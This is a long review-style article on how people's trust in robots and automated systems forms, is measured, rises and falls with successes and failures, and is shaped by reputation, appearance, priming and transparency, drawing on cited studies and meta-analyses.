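# Trust in autonomous robots and vehicles: how it forms, fails and is repaired, and how failures damage reputation

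## What trust in a robot means and how it is measured

Trust in a robot is a person's willingness to depend on it when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Research on it grew out of older work on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers, and borrows heavily from the psychology of trust between people. Trust matters most in safety-critical work, such as search and rescue, where a failure can injure or kill. Most rescue robots have been remotely controlled, but Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, expect later ones to choose how to pursue a goal. The people working beside them would then have to decide how much of the job to leave to the robot.

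Suppose a firefighter at the door of a smoke-filled room can either send in a small wheeled robot to look for casualties or crawl in herself. The robot's trustworthiness is how far it deserves her trust, given what it can and will do. Here, that includes whether it can find a person in thick smoke. If she sends it in and accepts its report of an empty room without checking, that is reliance, which is what she does as distinct from what she thinks. Her trust is calibrated if it matches what the robot can do in that room. If she trusts it more than its ability warrants (overtrust), she may leave someone behind. If she trusts it less than its ability warrants (undertrust), she may crawl under a weak ceiling unnecessarily.

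If she has never worked with the robot, she can rely only on swift trust, the provisional trust people give teammates with whom they have no history. Milivojevic, Sobhani and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*. She may take over the steering at a blocked doorway and hand it back afterwards, which researchers call variable autonomy. If the robot reports an empty room and the next crew finds a man behind the sofa, its failure to do what she expected is a trust violation. Whatever anyone says or does afterwards to restore her trust is trust repair. She may also think worse of a different robot from another maker, which is called spillover.

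### Attitude, intention and act

Two definitions of trust dominate the literature, and they differ slightly. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. In a sequence the paper takes from social psychology, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a firefighter believes a robot has searched three rooms today without getting stuck, so she comes to think it will help, intends to send it, and then does. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so a person can trust a machine without relying on it. An operator may have no time to switch it on, or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

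*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is about people in firms. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. This definition places trust one step further along the chain, at the intention. The paper also distinguishes trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust him with bad news. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. By the same reasoning, if a firefighter deploys a robot because her commander ordered it, that isn't evidence that she trusts it.

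Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) combine the two definitions in *Trust Us*. They rename Lee and See's trust "perceived trustworthiness" and argue that people weigh it against perceived risk, defined as the gains and losses people expect if they do without the machine. The result is the willingness that Mayer and colleagues described. This explains why the firefighter may send the robot under a sagging ceiling but leave it in the truck when she can see across the room, even if her opinion of it stays the same all day.

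### What makes a machine trustworthy

Mayer and colleagues divided trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so someone who trusts an analyst's work may not trust the analyst to telephone an important client. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, so someone whose principle is to pursue profit at any cost lacks integrity if the trusting person rejects that principle. The three can vary independently. For example, a well-meaning mentor who does not know the company can seriously damage a protégé's career.

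Ability is easy to apply to robots, though for a long time their record on it was poor. *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* (Ososky, Schuster and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2005 review by Carlson and Murphy in which unmanned ground vehicles ran for between 6 and 20 hours per failure, not counting repair time. Benevolence is harder to apply, because it is unclear what it would mean for a search robot to wish anybody well. Lee and See dealt with this by using three other headings: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended). Purpose replaces benevolence, so the good intentions in question are the designers' rather than the robot's.

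*What is it like to trust a rock?* (Lewis and Marsh, 2022) proposes a newer scheme that drops benevolence and uses capability, predictability and integrity. *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (Hunt, Baber and colleagues, 2023) turns these into three questions about a teammate. For capability, the question is whether the teammate is the most appropriate one for this task in this situation. For predictability, it is whether the teammate is acting in a way that fits the team's goals, the principles the team has set and the circumstances. For integrity, it is whether the teammate is acting to support the team and those principles. Predictability in this sense requires more than regular behaviour, so the boss who consistently punishes messengers would not count as predictable.

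Hunt and colleagues also judge integrity by each action in its context, rather than by the character behind it. A robot that leaves to recharge when nobody needs it has done nothing wrong, but leaving to recharge instead of helping a teammate counts against it. This approach suits robots well and requires no theory of what the other party is thinking, so a robot could judge its human teammates the same way. However, while Hunt and colleagues expect robots to share a team's goals and follow codified legal principles, they doubt that anyone can write down social values precisely enough for a machine to apply them, so they leave value judgements to the people.

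### Moral judgement of machines, and an objection

Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle have made the fullest case that people judge robots on integrity as well as competence. *MDMT* (2019) sets out their 16-item questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which has four dimensions: reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. They call the first two capacity trust and the last two moral trust. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), they tested whether the dimensions are distinct by dividing 798 participants among 32 conditions, which crossed four scenarios with the four dimensions and with a change in the robot's behaviour for better or worse. The change affected scores on all four subscales, but the overall pattern fitted two dimensions better than four, with reliable and capable forming one and ethical and sincere the other.

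So people can distinguish a robot that performs badly from one that misleads, at least when a questionnaire gives them the words. The ratings don't show whether people would use words like "sincere" unprompted, or whether moral trust changes what they hand over to a robot. Some behaviour in the field does suggest that people see robots as more than equipment. Ososky and colleagues repeat an account of a soldier in Iraq who ran across a battlefield under machine-gun fire to "rescue" his robot.

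Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting a machine. They hold that trust is reliance plus something else, such as an expectation of goodwill or a sense that the other party owes us something, and that a machine can supply neither. A ladder that breaks under someone who relied on it has not betrayed them. Al argues in *(E)-Trust and Its Function* that we should not apply the concept of trust to relations between people and AI, but grants that the usual version of the objection can be challenged, because it denies an attitude that some people do experience and because we seem able to trust animals and institutions.

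eCampusOntario's *The Elephant in the Room*, an open textbook chapter by Stephen Marsh, takes the replies further. A horse does not know that its rider trusts it, and a government does not know most of its citizens as individuals, so the trusted party's awareness cannot be a condition of trust. Marsh also leans on experiments by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves in the 1990s, in which people who had worked with a computer rated it more favourably on that same computer than they did on a different one in another room. They knew it was a machine and were polite to it anyway. That is evidence of manners more than of trust, and Marsh's claim that the one is an "extremely small step" from the other asks the reader to take the step without evidence. The conclusion he draws with Lewis is modest, however. Trust is a shortcut people use for deciding when to depend on something, they use it on machines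 whether or not they should, and researchers may as well study it.

That seems right for the experiments, because people can be willing to depend on a robot whatever we call that willingness. The objection is stronger when something goes wrong, because a robot cannot be held responsible for leaving a casualty behind. Anyone who feels wronged will have to look for a person or company to hold responsible instead.

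### Calibration

Ososky and colleagues argue that designers should aim for trust that matches what the robot can do, rather than for as much trust as possible.

| | The robot can do the task | The robot cannot do the task |
|---|---|---|
| **The person trusts it** | Calibrated trust: she uses it and gains by it | Overtrust, which leads to misuse |
| **The person does not trust it** | Undertrust, which leads to disuse | Calibrated trust: she does the job another way |

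In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between misuse and disuse of automation. Misuse is overreliance, which shows up as failures to monitor the machine or as biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, much of which they attributed to false alarms. They also used the term abuse for designers and managers automating a function without regard for its effects on the people left working around it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit the controllers might have brought.

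Ability comes in degrees, so Lee and See drew a graph instead of four boxes, plotting a person's trust against the machine's capability. Trust is well calibrated along the diagonal, where it matches capability. The graph can also show what they call poor resolution, which four boxes can't, where a person's trust barely changes while the machine's capability varies widely. Lee and See also consider how specific trust is. A firefighter with high functional specificity trusts the robot's heat camera but not its stair-climbing. With high temporal specificity, she trusts the camera less once the walls are as hot as a human body. Someone whose trust is right on average, but the same for every function and every room, will still misuse the robot in some situations and disuse it in others.

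Wisniewski and colleagues object that calibration is the wrong measure. A person can judge a machine's trustworthiness accurately and still make a bad decision, because she underrates her own ability to do without it or is unusually averse to risk. They would instead compare her decision with the one favoured by the real odds with and without the machine. This is the better test in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the odds. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to estimate how the firefighter would have fared in a room she never entered, and there is often only enough evidence to compare trust with the machine's ability.

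### How researchers measure trust

The most common way to measure trust in a robot is with a questionnaire. Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale, published in 2016, has 40 items and gives a score from 0 to 100 per cent; a 14-item version is short enough for a crew to fill in before a mission. *An Exploration of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Ayoub, Kerr and Villing, describes several other scales, including TOAST, which has nine items covering understanding and performance, and a later version of the MDMT, which has 20 items, each rated from 0 to 7. These scales do not all measure the same thing. Wisniewski and colleagues point out that many questionnaires mix items about whether a system helps the user with items about whether the user understands it. Understanding may contribute to trust, but a firefighter who understands how a robot gets lost in smoke has good reason not to trust it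 in a burning building.

Some trust scales have been tested less thoroughly than others. The HRI Scale Database's entry *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) records that the developers cut an initial 62 items to 32 and then to 16, and that they reported the scale's reliability, meaning roughly whether its items agree with one another. The entry lists no reported test of validity, which is whether the scale measures what it should. For the second version, the database found neither reliability nor validity reported in the paper it reviewed, though it notes that the paper refers readers to Ullman's dissertation for much of the detail. According to Webb and Hunt, *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues, 2021) found that people answering the same questionnaire picture robots differently, define its terms differently and find some of its questions ambiguous.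 A questionnaire also measures trust only at the moment it is given, and repeating it means stopping the work each time.

Researchers can instead count how often the firefighter delegates a room to the robot, overrides it, or goes in to check. These counts measure reliance directly and don't depend on people interpreting words the same way. But it is hard to infer trust from reliance. An operator who never overrides the robot may trust it completely, or may be too busy with a hose to look at the screen. Ososky and colleagues give the case of bomb disposal, where a soldier might always send the robot, however confident he is of disarming the device himself, because he would rather risk the robot than his own life. A count of delegations would put his trust at the maximum whether or not he trusted the robot. Wisniewski and colleagues accept use as a measure of trust only where the experimenter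 has controlled for workload, configuration errors and similar outside causes.

Gaze and physiological signals could be used to measure trust continuously without interrupting anyone. Webb and Hunt cite 2024 work by Hulle and colleagues that linked trust in an autonomous agent to how long people's eyes rest on one spot, where they look, how wide their pupils are and how open their eyes are. But pupils also widen in the dark and under mental effort, and people in a burning building face both. The method also requires people to wear sensors, which a crew assembled in an emergency will not have on. Webb and Hunt have also tried using movement synchrony, the degree to which a person and a robot move in step.

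Hunt and colleagues prefer to work from activity logs that a robot could read as easily as a person. Tags in their test area mark places as safe or hazardous, some about a metre up for people to scan and others at about 20 centimetres for wheeled robots. A server records who did what, to which object, where and when, all of which can be logged directly or inferred from the mission plan. A person's reason for acting depends on human values and is the hardest entry to fill from a log.

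Questionnaire scores and actual reliance can therefore differ. "To what degree do you trust the AI?" is a question about an attitude, and Wisniewski and colleagues say that the answer captures perceived trustworthiness, not trust. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes its own scale in much the same terms. Opinion also comes in degrees, while the decision to delegate is a yes or a no, so a shift too small to change the score can change the decision. The score also leaves out what the person stands to lose by doing without the machine. Questionnaires are still useful, since counts of delegation reveal little about why anyone delegated. But the harm comes from reliance, so a study that finds higher scores without examining behaviour has not shown that anyone will be safer or less safe around the robot.

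### Reputation

Everything so far has assumed that the person has the machine in front of her. Often she does not. Reputation is what people believe about a machine, a company or a technology from reports and not from their own use. Lee and See count it, along with gossip, among the things that shape trust before any contact. They give the example of engineers, whom people trust without knowing them because of the education and regulation that stand behind the profession. Mayer and colleagues thought that reports from others would matter most early in a relationship, and mainly as evidence of integrity, because benevolence takes direct dealings to discover. (Hunt and colleagues use the word a little differently, for a running record of a teammate's actions during one mission, some of which the person may have seen for herself.)

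Trust based on reputation is harder to correct than trust built on use. Someone who uses a robot every day learns, for example, that it copes with smoke but not with stairs, and her trust gains the specificity that Lee and See recommend. A person who has only heard that a rescue robot failed does not know which function failed or under what conditions, and has no occasion to find out. Reputation can also attach to things that nobody uses directly, such as a manufacturer or driverless cars in general. Its importance may vary between countries. Lee and See report a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents in which the Americans were more trusting of people in general and considered reputation more important, while the Japanese put more value on dealings based on personal relationships. That survey concerned trust between people, and when Lee and See wrote, there was very little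 research on whether the same holds for machines.

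## How people decide whether to trust a robot they have just met

A firefighter who first meets a search robot outside a burning building has to decide whether to send it in, though she has never seen it work. She can rely only on her own readiness to trust, her beliefs about robots in general, the robot's appearance, and perhaps her knowledge of its supplier and any training she has had on it. She can learn little from these about how the robot copes with smoke.

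### Swift trust

The concept of swift trust comes from 1990s research on temporary groups of people. Haring, Phillips and colleagues (2021) extended it to robots in *Applying the swift trust model to human-robot teaming*. The teams they have in mind have no shared history and little prospect of working together again. That second condition removes a reason for people to behave well. It matters less with a robot, because how carefully a robot works does not depend on whether it will meet the same person again.

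Webb and Hunt summarise the model as having four components. The first is the person's general tendency to trust. The second is imported information, meaning what the person already believes or has heard about the robot, including stereotypes and other people's assurances. The third is surface-level cues, which Patel, Napoli and colleagues (2022) define in *Advancing Human-Robot Teams* as the robot's physical characteristics. The fourth is the environment, which for a rescue crew would include smoke and a shortage of time. The model does not weight these components, so experiments have to determine how much each one matters. Few experiments have put people in teams with several moving robots, though Milivojevic and colleagues ran one in which a person searched alongside two.

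### Disposition and beliefs about robots

Some people are more trusting than others in general. *More Than a Feeling*, a study of how trust in a robot forms, reports that this disposition had a correlation with trust in the robot of 0.42 at the outset, 0.40 in the first trial and 0.20 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This fits the idea that people rely on their temperament until they have experience with the robot. But the sample was so small that only correlations of 0.40 or more could reach statistical significance, and the drop from 0.40 to 0.20 could easily be chance.

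Something similar happens in trust between people. *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier research in which co-workers of similar race and ethnicity trusted each other more at first, but the similarity mattered less once they had worked together for longer.

A person can be trusting by nature and still be wary of robots. A report for the Air Force Research Laboratory (2021), which compared trust in human and robot teammates, found that people hold biases against robot partners. *Trust in the Danger Zone* examined more specific beliefs by asking participants to judge 24 scenarios in which a robot assessed a possible threat. They rated their confidence in its analysis and how likely they were to act on its advice. People who believe automation either works perfectly or is useless tended to give lower ratings (a correlation of −0.27), while high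 expectations of automation were almost unrelated to the ratings (−0.07). All-or-none thinking was more weakly correlated with the same people's scores on a general trust questionnaire (−0.09), so it may affect how people judge particular dangerous situations more than how they see the robot overall.

People can also think too highly of a robot. Webb and Hunt imagine a rescuer who thinks of a robot as a loyal friend, like a trained dog, when it is running a simple loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. She might expect the robot to come back for her.

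### Supplier, certificates and training

Someone who knows nothing about a robot may still know a good deal about its provider. Webb and Hunt suggest that past dealings with the fire service or a branch of the military are likely to influence trust and could substitute for experience with the robot, as could certification by a trusted third party, but they report no experiment on either. Research on trust between people makes the influence of past dealings plausible. Hancock, Kessler and colleagues pooled 338 studies of such trust and found that, in the experiments, the best predictors of how trustworthy someone seemed were that person's reputation and how close the two people were. However, only 60 of the roughly 2,200 effects came from experiments. Even a fire service that deserves its good reputation may also buy a robot that cannot climb stairs. Certification would be better evidence,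 provided that the robot was tested in a building similar to the one where it is being used.

A robot's bad reputation can lead people to reject it before they have even switched it on. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, mention several occasions on which military units never took a robot out of its box, often because of its reputation or because it seemed complicated to operate. They also describe SWORD, a robot that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. Malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly, and soldiers never used it in the field. News of a different machine's failure may similarly discourage people from using a robot.

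Employers control training more directly than any other factor in trust, but researchers disagree about what it should be for. The 2011 paper called for training that encourages trust in specific robots, while noting that little research existed on the effect of training. Webb and Hunt would teach crews what a robot can do and where it is likely to fail. They leave open whether this works best hours, days or weeks before a mission.

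### What people are told in advance

Webb and Hunt use the term trust priming for deliberate attempts to shape what people think of a machine before they work with it. In the main experiment they cite, reported in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 310 people to talk for about half an hour with a mental-health companion chatbot and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, the researchers told one randomly chosen group that the agent had no motives, another that it cared about their well-being, and a third that it would try to deceive them. About half of each group then talked to a program based on the language model GPT-3, and the rest talked to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

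Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with the statement that the agent was trustworthy, from 1 to 7. The averages were:

| What people were told | GPT-3 | ELIZA |
|---|---|---|
| It has no motives | 4.59 | 1.88 |
| It cares about you | 5.13 | 1.83 |
| It will try to deceive you | 3.81 | 2.02 |

With GPT-3, the gap between the kind description and the hostile one was 1.3 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a sentence or two of introduction. With ELIZA, which people found repetitive and often nonsensical, the differences were no bigger than chance would produce. So a description seems to influence people's view of a machine that performs tolerably, but to have very little effect when the machine plainly performs badly.

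Zewe's MIT news article on the experiment, *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, reports that the positive description had the greater effect, because 88 per cent of the people who heard it believed it and only 44 per cent believed the hostile one. But the hostile description changed the trust ratings for GPT-3 more. Compared with the neutral description, it lowered the average by 0.78, while the positive one raised it by 0.54. Ruby Liu, one of the researchers, suggests that a warning may make people more suspicious in general even if they don't believe what it alleges, which would fit both results.

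These numbers may not apply to a search robot. Participants gave their ratings after half an hour of use, so the ratings mix expectation with experience. Expectation and experience also reinforced each other, because people who believed the agent was caring wrote to it more warmly and it answered more warmly in return. An operator's good opinion of a search robot does not make it search a room any better. A participant who misjudged the chatbot also risked much less than a firefighter who misjudges a search robot.

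### Appearance and voice

People judge a human face for trustworthiness in less than a tenth of a second, and they tend to trust adults with babyish features, such as large eyes and thin eyebrows. Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness of a Social Robot*, tested whether people also trust a robot more when it has such features. They used Furhat, a robot head with a face projected from behind onto a translucent mask. They made eight faces by varying eye size, eye shape and eyebrow thickness, and 32 people at the University of Sheffield sat opposite the robot and judged each one.

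For each face, participants rated five statements about trust on a seven-point scale. They also played a game in which they could give the robot some of their tokens. The tokens would multiply, and the robot could then return any number of them. Participants never learned what any robot returned, so they could judge it only by its face. Faces with round eyes averaged about 4.3 out of 7 and faces with narrow eyes about 3.7, and people also entrusted more tokens to the round-eyed ones. Larger eyes did not increase trust overall, and some participants found them "alien in appearance". The most trusted face had small round eyes and thin eyebrows (4.55), and the least trusted had small narrow eyes and thick eyebrows (3.33).

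*Botson* (2026), a paper on a low-cost social robot driven by a language model, wrongly cites this experiment as evidence that exaggerated, baby-like features earn more trust than realistic proportions. Barrow and Moore think the small round eyes did better because they were more in proportion to the face. The effect of eye shape was also modest, about half a point on the scale, and the participants, whose average age was 25, had nothing at stake beyond a chance of a £25 voucher.

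A robot's resemblance to a person can raise or lower trust in it. *Botson* reviews a study in which people preferred playing rock-paper-scissors with Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, to playing with an AI that had no body, and were less suspicious of Pepper. It also reviews work in which very human-like robots unsettled people and earned less trust than robots that looked mechanical. This discomfort is called the uncanny valley. In a meta-analysis of 72 studies, Karl MacDorman and others estimated this effect at about one standard deviation, which is large. However, that figure measures dislike and unease, and a person may find a robot creepy and still rely on it to find the way out.

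When a robot talks, people can judge its voice and what it says as well as its face. Barrow and Moore count voice among the influences on trust, but kept it out of their experiment by giving all instructions in writing. Research on language models offers some evidence of how people judge a machine they converse with. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, studied more than 2,000 conversations. How warm a model seemed, and how well it seemed to grasp what the user was thinking and feeling, predicted both how much people trusted it and how human it seemed to them. Competence predicted only trust, so people can trust a machine that seems capable without seeing it as human. If this carries over to robots that run on language models, people may trust a fluent one within a minute of switching it on, though its fluency would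 not show whether it can cross a floor covered in debris.

### How much each factor counts

Two meta-analyses led by Peter Hancock, which pool results from many studies, compare how robot, human and environmental factors influence trust. The 2011 analysis started from 29 studies, of which 10 supplied correlations and 11 supplied experimental results. Robot factors had an average correlation with trust of 0.24, compared with 0.11 for environmental factors and 0.09 for human factors. Among robot factors, the average correlation was 0.34 for performance, such as reliability and the rate of false alarms, and 0.03 for attributes such as personality and human likeness.

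The experiments gave a similar order. Changes to the robot shifted trust by 0.67 standard deviations on average, enough to put a typical person in the higher-trust group above about three quarters of the other group. Changes to the environment shifted it by 0.47. The figure for human factors was −0.02, but it came from two studies, one with no effect and the other with a large negative one. Hancock and colleagues rightly warned against concluding that the person doesn't matter.

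By 2021 there was much more research to pool. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) tabulates the correlations from the later meta-analysis, which it uses as a benchmark for a computer model. The last column below converts each correlation into the chance that, of two people picked at random from a study, the one who scored higher on the factor is also the more trusting. That chance would be 50% if the factor had no bearing on trust. The conversion assumes that both measures follow a bell curve.

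| Factor | Correlation with trust | 95% interval | Higher scorer trusts more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: performance | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.65 | 70% |
| Robot: attributes | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.52 | 65% |
| Human: ability | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 59% |
| Human: characteristics | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 | 57% |
| Environment: team | 0.27 | 0.15 to 0.38 | 59% |
| Environment: task | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 | 55% |

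In the meta-analysis, robot factors again predict trust best. The robot's performance accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in trust (the square of 0.60), and human characteristics for about 5 per cent. *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), a paper on older adults and assistive robots, summarises the meta-analysis likewise and adds that personality, culture, expertise and comfort with robots still significantly influence trust. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* notes that human factors, which had looked negligible in 2011, now matter.

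Kalluri gives two sizes for the meta-analysis, 69 studies with 7,769 participants and 142 studies with 7,458. The figure of 142 is the sum of the six rows and probably counts a study once for each row it contributes to, so the number of separate studies is more likely 69.

These figures mostly describe people who have already dealt with the robot. In the studies pooled in 2011, researchers almost always measured trust once, with a questionnaire, after an interaction. The factor that predicts trust best is therefore the one that a firefighter meeting a robot for the first time cannot observe. She can only form an expectation of it, and *Between Fear and Trust* reports that expected performance was one of two new human factors that the 2021 analysis found to predict trust. (The other was satisfaction with the interaction, which also has to wait until she has used the robot.)

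*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, comes closer to her position. They grouped studies from 2011 to 2020 by what made the user vulnerable: depending on a robot of uncertain competence, giving it personal information, risking money, or standing near a large, heavy machine. Trust was most likely to increase in the first group, and they conclude that developers should work on performance where users are unsure how reliable a robot will be. The advice is sensible, but their evidence for singling out this group is weak, because they found no significant difference when they compared the four situations with one another.

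### Transparency

Transparency means letting people see a robot's intentions, reasoning and limits. Kalluri describes one scheme with three levels, in which the robot shows its current state, then its reasoning, then what it expects to happen. Webb and Hunt expect people who know how a robot makes decisions to feel more confident in it and trust it more. Many designers share this view, but it cannot hold in every case, because an explanation may reveal a weakness, as with the robot that gets lost in smoke.

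Kalluri's evidence that transparency affects trust is weaker than it appears. Kalluri reports a correlation of 0.45 between transparency and trust, but reports the same correlation and interval for warmth and communication. The figure is pooled across all robot attributes, so it does not isolate transparency. Kalluri's simulation also finds that transparency affects trust, but the simulated robots have a transparency setting that affects the outcomes of their interactions, so the result reflects an assumption of the model.

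There is a stronger case that transparency makes trust more accurate. Kalluri cites 2024 work by Kox and colleagues in which transparency could prevent overtrust by setting realistic expectations, and undertrust by explaining behaviour that would otherwise look like a fault. Too much information is a burden, because people have to attend to it while doing something else. Ososky and colleagues likewise treat a person's understanding of a robot as a way to calibrate trust. Webb and Hunt also accept this in practice, since their plan for a mission includes lowering trust when a robot's abilities no longer suit the task. The rescuer who took the robot for a trained dog should trust it less after a successful explanation of how it works.

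## How trust changes with each success and failure

Once the firefighter has sent the robot into a few rooms, she can judge it by how well it searched them rather than by its face or its supplier. Each search gives her a reason to revise her trust. Researchers who asked people to rate their trust after every task have found that it falls more after a failure than it rises after a success.

### The size of gains and losses

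Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured the difference with a memory test. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures and then, in 40 trials, tried to pick which of two pictures they had seen. In each trial they made a first choice, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether it was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. It was software, not a robot, and people could lose only part of a small bonus for a wrong answer.

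| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice lowered trust in the aid roughly two and a half to three times as much as good advice raised it. Earlier experiments had found the same imbalance, but they included only one or two failures in a long run of successes, so the surprise of a rare failure could have explained it. In this experiment, the least reliable aid was wrong in 12 of 40 trials.

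People also lost more trust when an error had worse consequences. When their first answer was right and the aid's advice was wrong, they lost 5.0 points of trust if they ended up with the wrong answer, but 3.7 if they ended up with the right one. Psychologists call this outcome bias, since the aid's error was the same in both cases. A robot that wrongly reports an empty room would likewise lose less trust if the firefighter checked the room anyway. People gained more trust in the aid when it was right and they had been wrong (1.9 points) than when both were right (1.2 points).

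The aid's overall reliability had no significant effect on how much any single success or failure changed trust. People trusted the less reliable aids less because they saw them fail more often. After the last trial, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70 per cent of the time, 74 for the one that was right 80 per cent of the time, and 82 for the one that was right 90 per cent of the time.

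### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned these patterns into a formula. They represent a person's trust after each task by a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust) whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Each success adds a fixed amount, w_s, to α, and each failure adds another fixed amount, w_f, to β. The model predicts the person's trust as the mean of the curve, α/(α+β). The starting values of α and β and the weights w_s and w_f differ from person to person. *TIP* (2023), a paper on teams of several people and robots, points out that online marketplaces can score sellers with a similar tally.

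Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the firefighter starts with α=6 and β=4, so her trust is 0.60. Let w_s be 1 and w_f be 3, so that a failure weighs three times as much as a success. Five successes raise α to 11 and her trust to 11/15, or about 0.73. One failure then raises β to 7 and lowers her trust to 11/18, or about 0.61, almost where it began. She needs nine more successes to bring it back to at least 11/15.

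It follows from the formula that undoing one failure takes (w_f/w_s) × trust/(1 − trust) successes, rounded up, where trust is the level just before the failure. With the same weights, the number needed rises from three when trust was 0.50 to 27 when it was 0.90.

Part of this imbalance would appear even if people weighed successes and failures equally, because someone who expects a robot to succeed learns more from a failure than from a success. With equal weights and trust of 0.75, the model predicts that trust will fall about three times as far after a failure as it will rise after a success, which is close to what Yang and colleagues observed. Their ratings alone therefore don't show that people are biased against machines that fail. Guo and Yang found better evidence of this bias by fitting the model to individuals, for whom the weight on failures (w_f) was generally larger than the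 weight on successes (w_s).

If failures do weigh more than successes, trust may never catch up with a robot's reliability. In the model, trust settles at a level that depends on the robot's success rate and on the two weights. If a failure counts three times as much as a success, trust in a robot that succeeds nine times in ten settles at 0.75. If trust means the chance of success that a person expects, she will undertrust the robot however long she works with it.

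### How well the model predicts

Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. The drones' threat detector was right 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model predicted each person's ratings from the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

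The Beta model's typical error in predicting trust was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a time-series model from 1992 and 0.139 for a more recent model called OPTIMo. The comparison somewhat favours the Beta model, because Guo and Yang removed inputs that the other two normally use, such as how often the person intervenes. They also didn't compare it with the simplest possible rule, that trust stays where the person last reported it. That rule might do quite well, since most people's ratings settled after the early trials. When the Beta model received a new rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085.

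The model also fitted some people much better than others. Most people behaved roughly as it predicts, but some people's ratings swung widely throughout, and four people reported almost no trust from beginning to end. More successes would probably not have raised those four people's trust.

The model assumes that the person sees how every task turns out. In practice she sees the robot succeed only if she uses it, so low trust can persist. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*. In a simulated hospital, 16 people decided 60 times whether to let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steer it themselves. The researchers fitted a model in which trust is either high or low. People with high trust sent the robot alone at least 91 per cent of the time, and people with low trust about half the time. A success had a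 0.21 probability of moving a person from low to high trust. A failure had a probability of between 0.12 and 0.33 of moving a person from high to low, depending on what the robot told them afterwards.

High trust usually survived one failure, but low trust lasted. At the robot's success rate of three quarters in solo deliveries, a person with low trust would go through about 13 deliveries on average before a success restored high trust. These probabilities are rough because there were only 16 participants. Low trust was also the better attitude for earning points in this experiment, because steering the robot by hand always earned 30 points, while a solo delivery earned 12.5 on average (50 for a success, minus 100 for a failure).

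### Early and late failures

In the Beta model, the order of successes and failures does not affect the final level of trust. A robot that fails ten of its first 20 tasks and then completes the next 80 ends up as trusted as one that completes 80 tasks and then fails ten of the last 20. But an early failure causes a larger immediate drop, because the person has less experience with the robot. In the illustration above, the failure after five successes lowers trust by 0.12. After 100 tasks with a robot that succeeds nine times in ten, another failure would lower it by less than 0.02.

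Some evidence suggests that early failures damage trust more than later ones. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), people using vehicle automation rated their trust at each intersection. Their trust typically fell sharply when they first saw that the automation was imperfect, then recovered gradually while it worked well. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), trust in a robot fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after its first failure, and did not fall significantly further after later failures. The paper also cites work by Nesset and colleagues in which the first failure did the most damage.

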